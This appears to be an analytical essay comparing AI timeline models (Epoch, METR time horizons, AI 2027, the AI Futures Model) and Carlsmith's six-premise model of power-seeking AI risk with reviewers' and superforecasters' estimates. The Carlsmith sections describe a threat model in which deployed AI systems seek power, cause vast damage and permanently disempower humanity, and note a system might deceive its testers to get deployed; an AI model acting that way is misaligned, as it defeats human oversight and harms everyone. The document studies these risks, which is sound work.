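In May 2023 the research group Epoch released a compute model called the direct approach. It resembles Cotra's model, except that it uses scaling laws instead of comparisons with the brain. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past AI systems, that relate the amount of computation used in training to how well a system predicts text. Epoch used them to estimate how much computation it would take to train a system to write long passages that a judge could hardly tell from human ones.

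Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament had forecast some of the inputs to Epoch's model, so FRI and the researcher Rose Hadshar ran the model with those forecasts. Its output is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI with an economic effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress per year | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
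| Spending on the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| **Median year from the model** | **2036** | **2065** | **2052** |
| Chance by 2070, from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070, forecasters' own view | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The three columns use the same equations, but their dates differ by up to 29 years. Growth in spending made the most difference, followed closely by algorithmic progress. The forecasters' ranges barely overlap with Epoch's, partly because Epoch had newer research. One team had observed that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million.

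The tournament's question about algorithmic progress used image recognition, the same measure that misled Cotra. Actual progress in frontier AI was about threefold a year, within Epoch's range and well above both other forecasts. Epoch's defaults extended past trends, so following the trend again beat the judgement of individual forecasters, as it often did in the tournament.

Putting superforecasters' inputs into Epoch's model lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2070 from 76% to 53%, but the superforecasters' own answer was 3.75%. Different inputs therefore account for about a third of the gap between Epoch's output and the superforecasters' answer, and doubts about the model itself account for the rest. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. A person can accept that developers will have enough computing power and still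 doubt that it will produce human-level AI, or that human-level AI will make the economy grow that fast. Arguing about spending would not bring that person's forecast much closer to Epoch's.

### Extending the growth in task length

Time-horizon models don't require a guess about how much computation a mind needs. METR gives AI systems software tasks that take a human expert from seconds to many hours, and estimates each system's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

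To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to choose a horizon that counts as having arrived. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the required horizon divided by the present one. Suppose the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026 and the milestone needs one working year, or 2,000 hours. Then

log₂(2,000 ÷ 1.5) = 10.4 doublings

If each doubling takes four months, the doublings take 41.5 months in total and end in late 2029. If the milestone needs three working years and each doubling takes 5.5 months, there are 12 doublings and they end in late 2031. The table includes some other assumptions.

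| 80% horizon required | First doubling | Later doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 4 months | Same length | Mid-2028 |
| One working year | 4 months | Same length | Late 2029 |
| One working year | 6.9 months (210 days) | Same length | Early 2032 |
| Three working years | 5.5 months | Same length | Late 2031 |
| One working year | 4 months | Each 10% shorter than the last | Mid-2028 |
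| One working year | 4 months | Each 10% longer than the last | Late 2031 |

The starting point matters least. Todd dates an 80% horizon of 3 hours to April 2026, and starting from there removes one doubling, or four months. The choice of required horizon matters more, but Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project once gave his range of uncertainty as one month to a hundred years of work, and even that spans only about ten doublings. Whether the doubling time stays constant matters a great deal. If the required horizon is one working year and each doubling takes four months, any forecast earlier than late 2029 has to assume that progress will speed up.

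One argument for a speed-up is that AI may do more and more of the work of improving AI. Another is that the horizon itself may grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which doubling at a constant rate would never reach. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, offers a more practical reason. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, but most year-long projects consist of smaller pieces. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by handing pieces to copies of itself. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since someone has to divide up the project and keep all of it in mind.

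Doublings in task length are also less equal in difficulty than the graph suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time. That supports extending the trend from today's horizons, but growth rates from the years when AI was passing through the 2-to-30-minute range are a poor guide to future growth.

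### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were later, and readers often mistook the scenario for the median. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". Each added detail makes a story easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

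The story drew on a timeline model for a "superhuman coder", an AI that would do a company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. One version extended METR's trend and added a speed-up from AI research. With median inputs, it gave an arrival date of January 2027 if horizons grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially.

In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique. One objection was that the accelerating curve largely determines the answer. The fifth row of the table above shows how. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last and the first takes four months, then all the doublings there could ever be, without end, take

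4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months

The horizon becomes infinite in August 2029, before the plain exponential reaches one working year. The present ability of AI also has little effect on the forecast. Starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter, about five seconds, delays a one-year horizon by only nine months, so the forecast depends mainly on the shape of the curve.

titotal also argued that the authors had given little reason to choose that shape, that they had not checked the model properly against past data, and that a graph they had shared publicly did not show what the model actually produced.

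The authors replied that forecasters often use intuitive estimates successfully, and asked whether titotal would make the same complaint about biological anchors. They defended the accelerating curve with the argument about infinite horizons. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged that the original graph contained an error. The authors themselves later found that they had implicitly assumed software improvements never get harder to find, and that a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could replace human coders.

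titotal seems to have been right about the mechanics. The authors' argument does show that the curve must bend upwards at some point if AI is ever to surpass humans at tasks of every length. But it doesn't show whether the bend comes at ten hours or ten thousand, and the forecast depends on that.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the old model. The new one still uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding, but it models the research process in more detail. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, up to the limit of its computing power. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill called research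 taste. After that, AI improves AI without human help, and progress accelerates or fades depending on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Running the model many times with different inputs produces a range of dates.

With Lifland's median inputs, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the delay of about five years as follows:

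- about two years from a smaller speed-up before AI could replace human coders, mainly because the authors now allowed for diminishing returns and for weaker help from early AI systems;
- about a year from slower projected growth in computing power and staff;
- about a year from counting the computing power that experiments need;
- about a year from other revised inputs, including slower growth in horizons than they had expected.

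So most of the delay came from rethinking the equations. Very little had happened in the world to cause it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted the results by judgement. Lifland moved his date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model. Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030, though he felt intuitively that the milestone couldn't be more than five years away. He also ran the model without accelerating horizons, which moved the date from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he used the faster recent doubling time of about four months.

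Here is how the two authors' median dates have moved since.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in horizons, and for Kokotajlo a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new methods alongside time horizons |
| November 2026 | 2027, for the harder milestone of a superhuman AI researcher | 2027, for the same milestone | METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic |

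By April 2026, METR had revised its task suite and measured new models, whose time horizons continued the fast growth seen since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

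In the plain extrapolation, lowering the requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about nine months at the old rate. Shortening each of the remaining 10.4 doublings from 5.5 months to 4 saves about another 16 months. The first change is a judgement about what a horizon means, which measurements did not require. A reader who sees only that the model's date moved might easily attribute the whole shift to new data.

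**August: new methods.** By then the authors had become unhappy with time horizons as a foundation. They could not say which horizon an automated coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added one method based on AI companies' revenue and another, which they preferred, based on coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It equals 1 when AI gives no help, so the authors extrapolate the amount above 1. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the level for an automated coder at 20 and the doubling time of the excess at five months. Then

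log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 4.2 doublings

which take about 21 months and end in May 2028.

This version is simpler and its target is better defined, but nobody knows the starting value well. METR's study of programmers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, the average estimate from Anthropic's staff was 4. The same calculation would give a date of May 2029 if the true value were 1.2 and September 2027 if it were 4.

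All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But this agreement deserves less weight than it might seem to, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and already had views on timelines. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that unconscious bias may have influenced their choices, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before settling on his inputs for it.

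Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed considerably, even though they used the same equations. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the automated coder would arrive by April 2030 if development went as fast as technically possible, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The biggest revision came less than three months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on employee interviews and internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

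Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. One way to get this figure is to credit AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. The chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their August model.

They responded by keeping the model but using only the simulation runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in these runs was February 2027. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the authors now expected the milestone in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

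Filtering makes sense if one of the remaining runs describes the world correctly. But when something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, there is reason to doubt the model's equations, which filtering leaves unchanged. The authors looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion. The simple extrapolations don't provide much independent support either, because several of them also rely on Anthropic's own figures and staff surveys.

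The estimate behind the revision is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying measurement as a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If 1.4 were right and AI again accounted for 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.3. Outsiders can't determine which figure is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

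Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, raises two further objections in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). First, Anthropic may have gained speed partly from having more computing power for experiments, rather than for training. Second, even if AI is automating AI research, that doesn't show how soon a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that beats experts at everything else. People who expect a long delay usually expect it at that later step, for instance because data on other kinds of work are slow to collect. The AI Futures forecasts put the chance of AI that dominates top experts in all fields before 2028 at 35% to 65%, so they depend heavily on that step being short.

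In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also doubts that METR's report should have surprised people so much, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. If he is right, part of November's revision corrected earlier forecasts that had discounted what the companies said.

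### How the forecasts have compared with events

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that real progress was moving at 65% of the predicted pace, and later estimated 75%. By August 2026, their estimates ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. At 65% of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive in 2028; at 75%, it would arrive in mid-2027.

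The measures behind the average differed widely. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. Revenue at the largest AI company was well above the prediction. Todd notes that the scenario had $38 billion a year for September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research were lower than predicted, mainly because the authors had come to think their starting estimate was too high.

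The grade for a forecast of time horizons can depend heavily on what counts as the prediction. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a reader replied that the *AI 2027* graph showed four hours by the end of the year. Reaching four hours would have taken more than three doublings in under five months. Horizons grew in 2025 at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the underlying model. It seems fair to count the miss, because the graph was what the public had seen, but the model deserves some credit for producing a trajectory close to what happened.

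Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's forecasts since 2021 have held up well on what AI can do but much worse on politics and culture. For example, *AI 2027* had China merging its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with each other.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth seemed to have sped up. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from 5 hours for the best model in January. One more doubling would reach 24 hours, and ten months remained. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours.

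The 12-hour estimate had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. The problem has since worsened. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

This makes the trend hard to check. An 80% horizon of 3 hours in April 2026, doubling every four months, would reach 12 hours by December. In October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track, which would mean that growth had slowed to a doubling every eight months. A reconstruction from other benchmarks gives 26.7 hours on 1 September. The current 80% horizon, on which many timelines are based, may therefore be uncertain by two doublings or more.

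### Naam's argument from work inside companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the curves no longer reflect real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI to get the length of task that AI completes with 80% success. He then compares these lengths with horizons he reconstructs from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

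For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon on the original *AI 2027* curve was more than 110 times as long as either company's. The 26.7-hour figure for 1 September also comes from Naam's reconstruction. He puts it at 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

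Exponential growth can close a gap of this size quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. The AI Futures model also doesn't treat METR's tasks as equivalent to real work. It requires a benchmark horizon of a year or more for an automated coder, partly because the benchmark leaves out so much of what an employee does. If real work always lagged by the same factor, setting that requirement correctly would account for the lag.

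Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the curves predict, so the gap widened. This finding is more serious than the other because, if the gap keeps widening, no fixed adjustment will work. Gains on benchmarks will correspond to smaller and smaller gains on the work that AI has to automate.

The comparison calls for caution for several reasons. Employees ask for things that AI cannot deliver because the request is unclear or needs access it doesn't have. If more than one request in five is impossible, no system can succeed 80% of the time, and an 80% horizon would depend more on the requests than on the AI. Staff may also give harder jobs to better models. Five months at one company is a short record, and the long horizons are reconstructed from other tests, not measured by METR. Naam acknowledges objections about impossible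 tasks and the benchmark index, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in his data.

METR's finding and Naam's may both be correct. METR measured the speed of improvement on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, while Naam looked at everyday work at OpenAI and Google, most of which is probably much messier. AI research includes both kinds of work. A company could automate the well-specified part and still be limited by the rest, which would fit Naam's data even if Anthropic is moving faster than before. People building timeline models need better evidence on how much of AI research is well specified.

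### Whether the models beat simpler methods

A complicated model is only worth building if it forecasts better than a straight-line extrapolation or than its authors would without it. The biological anchors model did not clearly meet this standard. Its argument that computing power would drive progress was good, and most people in 2020 did not take it seriously enough. But most of the anchors did not change the forecast date, and a much simpler calculation with the same growth rates would have been wrong by about as much.

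In April 2025, the model behind *AI 2027* gave Lifland of AI Futures a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he distrusted it and forecast 2030. In December 2025, a new model seemed to support his later date. But by November 2026, he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. If that forecast is right, the old model, despite its bug and missing diminishing returns, was closer than either his judgement or the improved model. This would be partly luck, since some of the old model's errors happened to push the date in the right direction.

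None of these milestones has arrived, so this compares forecasts with a later forecast, not with an outcome. The short-run evidence is thin. Cotra's judgement moved her in the right direction from the long-run trend, but not far enough. The August model gave a probability of less than 4% to the acceleration that METR then estimated. The simple extrapolations in the November update look better, but they were made with knowledge of METR's report, so they are still untested as predictions.

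The models have been more useful for locating disagreements. They show that someone who expects an automated coder in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2034 may agree about every measurement so far and differ only about whether doubling times will get shorter. They also show which measurements would help. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than time horizons if the data existed, and within eight months the authors had built a version that extrapolated uplift.

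A proper comparison would take little work. The forecasters revise their forecasts several times a year and keep the old ones online. With each revision, they could publish three probability distributions for the next few months' benchmark scores, uplift and revenue: one from the full model, one from a plain exponential and one from their own judgement. A few years of these would show whether the full model's added complexity helps. The headline dates are less suitable for scoring. Since August 2026, the forecasters have made them conditional on development going as fast as technically possible, so if companies or governments slow it down, the absence of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will not show that the forecast was wrong.

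## Models that break AI risk into steps

A timeline model gives a date for powerful AI but no probability that it will do harm. To estimate that probability, some researchers list the events that would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, give each a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It covers only the risk that by 2070 people will build AI systems that seek power in unintended ways and permanently lose control of them.

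### Six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It also makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that is accurate enough to represent what the system could gain from power over people.

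| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
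| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. Carlsmith was least sure how to think about the third premise. Developers train AI systems by rewarding good behaviour, which doesn't give them direct control over a system's goals. But ordinary testing should reveal many problems, and a system would hide them only if it cared about being deployed and could deceive its testers.

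On the fourth premise, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, but doubted that every developer would heed them. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far short of humans losing control. But a world that had let AI cause that much damage would be poorly placed to recover.

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate for similar scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them he had come to consider more likely.

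### How much small changes matter

Someone a little more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first five premises might give the six 80%, 90%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 95%. Each figure is within 20 percentage points of his, but the product is 19.7%, almost four times his. Lowering Carlsmith's first five figures by the same number of points instead gives 50%, 70%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 95%, with a product of 0.7%. Two people who each stay within 20 points of Carlsmith on every premise can therefore reach final estimates that differ by a factor of about thirty.

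Carlsmith found much the same when he tried his own low and high values, which gave totals from about 1% to 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

The model makes it easy to change one input. Someone who is now certain that APS systems will be possible by 2070 can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the overall estimate to 7.9%. But if these systems arrive early, researchers will have had less time to make them safe, so the later probabilities should probably change too.

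### Twelve reviewers, one model

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the argument, and most of them filled in their own probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Reviewers didn't have to calculate these overall estimates by multiplying their probabilities for the individual steps. The table shows a selection.

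| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. Damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
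| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's estimates are further apart than those of any two people in FRI's debates. Multiplying Kokotajlo's steps gives a probability about two million times Thorstad's. On a logarithmic scale, more than four-fifths of that gap comes from two premises, which concern how hard it is to make systems that don't seek power and whether power-seeking systems would end human control. The two almost agree about when APS systems will be possible.

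Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the overall risk at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that APS systems would exist by 2070, but thought severe damage was almost certain if they did exist and were hard to align. The engineer was confident that such systems would exist and trusted people to catch the problems before they caused severe damage. If the two had been asked only for the total, they would have seemed to agree. If APS systems had appeared the following year, Wallace's estimate should have risen about tenfold and the engineer's hardly at all.

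### Superforecasters fill in the same model

Superforecasters from the company Good Judgment also reviewed the argument, under a contract for which Open Philanthropy recommended $231,000. Twenty-one of them first worked alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where other superforecasters joined them and they could challenge each other. Everyone could make final updates in May 2023.

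| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' medians, September 2022 | Superforecasters' medians, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Hard to align | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Loss of power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

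By May 2023 the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, with probabilities that multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for him. Their probabilities for the other three multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for him. So they thought developers would quite likely be tempted to deploy dangerous systems, but that those systems were very unlikely to take control permanently. Participants in FRI's tournament had shown a similar pattern, agreeing more about what AI would be able to do than about its effects.

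Part of the gap comes from the last premise, whether permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics rather than forecasting. If the superforecasters had given that premise his 95% instead of their 40%, the product of their estimates would be 0.5%.

In May 2023 the superforecasters' overall estimate was about five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. They could all still have been consistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people forecast two steps, at 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%. The median for each step is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%, but the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%.

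The individual answers from September 2022 are a better check. Eighteen people gave a single number for the total, and 13 of those totals match the product of the person's own steps after rounding. Most of them probably just multiplied. But one person gave a total of 5% with steps that multiply to 0.007%, and another gave 15% with steps that multiply to 0.4%. Either these two made a mistake or they had in mind routes to catastrophe that the six premises don't cover.

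Between the two rounds, the overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%, while the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. It's hard to tell how much the discussion contributed to these changes, because new people had also joined and OpenAI had released ChatGPT by the second round.

Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to have made the superforecasters more worried. Ten of the original 21 counted as AI experts, and their median total was about 0.15%, compared with 0.35% for the rest. These are different people, so the comparison doesn't show how a superforecaster would react to hearing from an AI expert.

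Carlsmith didn't change his view much either, though he became somewhat more sceptical of it. The superforecasters' written arguments mostly hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how much their record on short-run questions should count, and he already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence. The superforecasters gave it a 40% chance of existing by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2200 through loss of control. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe. The group's answers therefore imply 0.2%, 1% or 2.4% for closely related dangers, depending on how the estimate was obtained, so "the superforecasters' estimate" could refer to figures that differ by a factor of twelve. The later deadline and the different definitions may explain some of the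 difference.

### The multiple stage fallacy

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a person can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, and calls this the multiple stage fallacy. Most people hesitate to assign a probability above 90% to a future event. If each step has a probability of 90%, the product is 53% for six steps and 28% for twelve. At 80% per step, the products are 26% and 7%. The number of steps an author chooses can therefore change the answer.

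In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, supposed a 50% chance at each, and got about 2%. Trump's win can't prove that estimate wrong, since it is a single outcome, but the estimate was probably too low. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

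The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Considered separately, every step looks like 50%, and three of those multiply to 12.5%. The correct probability is

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%

If the first step happens, that is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the second step should then get 68%. If both happen, the third should get about 76%. Multiplying 50%, 68% and 76% gives 26%, the correct probability that all three steps happen. Multiplication works for related steps as long as the forecaster estimates each one assuming that all the earlier steps have happened, so critics who say it requires independent steps are not quite right.

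Carlsmith accepts that people find this difficult, but he replies that a direct guess has the opposite problem, since it can hide how many things have to happen. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. But he chose those numbers to be consistent with the original six, so this is a weak test, as he more or less admits.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 paper by the health economist Bates, provides a little evidence on how large the effect is. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. Respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, assuming AGI is invented, both directly and through steps adapted from Carlsmith's.

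| | Direct estimate | Product of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| The 14 who called themselves experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

Going through the steps lowered the estimate by about a fifth for the whole group and a quarter for the experts. Yudkowsky would predict a decrease, but this one is far smaller than the differences among Carlsmith's reviewers. Respondents also gave both answers in the same survey, so some may have adjusted one to fit the other. The lower estimates may also be more accurate.

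Two of the reviewers, Nate Soares and Eli Lifland, objected more fundamentally to the choice of steps. Like some of the concerned participants in FRI's debates, they would instead list the things that all have to go right for humanity to survive and multiply those chances. Soares gave the first premise 85% and considered failure so likely at the later steps that his total probability of catastrophe was above 77%. Carlsmith did write reversed versions of his argument, which give a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. But they don't address the objection, because they only restate the same six steps with each probability subtracted from 100%.

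### Routes the steps leave out

Even if every number is right, the product covers only catastrophes that pass through all the steps. Carlsmith calls it a lower bound for this reason. For example, somebody might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system might seek power without all the APS properties. The argument also excludes catastrophes in which people use obedient AI against other people. Lifland's estimate rose from 30% to between 35% and 40% when he counted every existential catastrophe that AI might cause.

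A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* pointed out that an author can lower an estimate by defining the danger more narrowly, which moves some risk into a category that nobody counts. Readers may then mistake the smaller number for the total risk. The warning applies to comparisons of Carlsmith's 5% with the tournament's figures, because FRI asked about extinction from AI by any route but didn't include a permanent loss of power that left people alive.

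Estimates that use the same steps are also less independent than they look. One participant in the tournament recalled that about an eighth of their group had put their own numbers into Carlsmith's model, so those estimates probably share any omissions in his model.

### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

Bates mainly argued that people are very unsure of the probability at each step, and that using a single number for each step hides this. To show the uncertainty, Bates had a computer pick one respondent's answer for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, then multiply them. After 5,000 repetitions, just over half of the products were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or more.

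A simpler case shows why the results cluster at the low end. Suppose there are six steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 30% or 90%.

| Steps at 90% | How often | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 34% | 0.7% or less |
| 3 | 31% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 23% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 9% | 17.7% |
| 6 | 2% | 53.1% |

The median product is 2.0% and the mean is 4.7%, with about two-thirds of the cases below the mean. A low probability at one step makes the whole product small, and high probabilities at other steps can't offset it because no probability exceeds 1.

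But allowing for uncertainty doesn't change the mean risk of catastrophe. The average probability at each step is 60%, and multiplying six steps at 60% gives the same 4.7%. With uncertainty included, the risk is probably smaller than 4.7%, but there is some chance that it is very large.

Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds in the simulations. The ordinary mean was about 9.6%. These two averages can differ widely. If a fair coin decided which of two machines you had to stand next to, and one explodes half the time and the other once in ten thousand times, your chance of an explosion would be 25%. That is the ordinary mean, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1%. If Bates's simulations represent worlds we might be living in, 9.6% is the number to use. The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are several people's forecasts of one event, and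 it has done well in tests of ways to combine forecasts. The survey answers partly fit both descriptions, which is why commenters on the essay argued at length about which mean to use. Bates preferred that readers look at the whole distribution.

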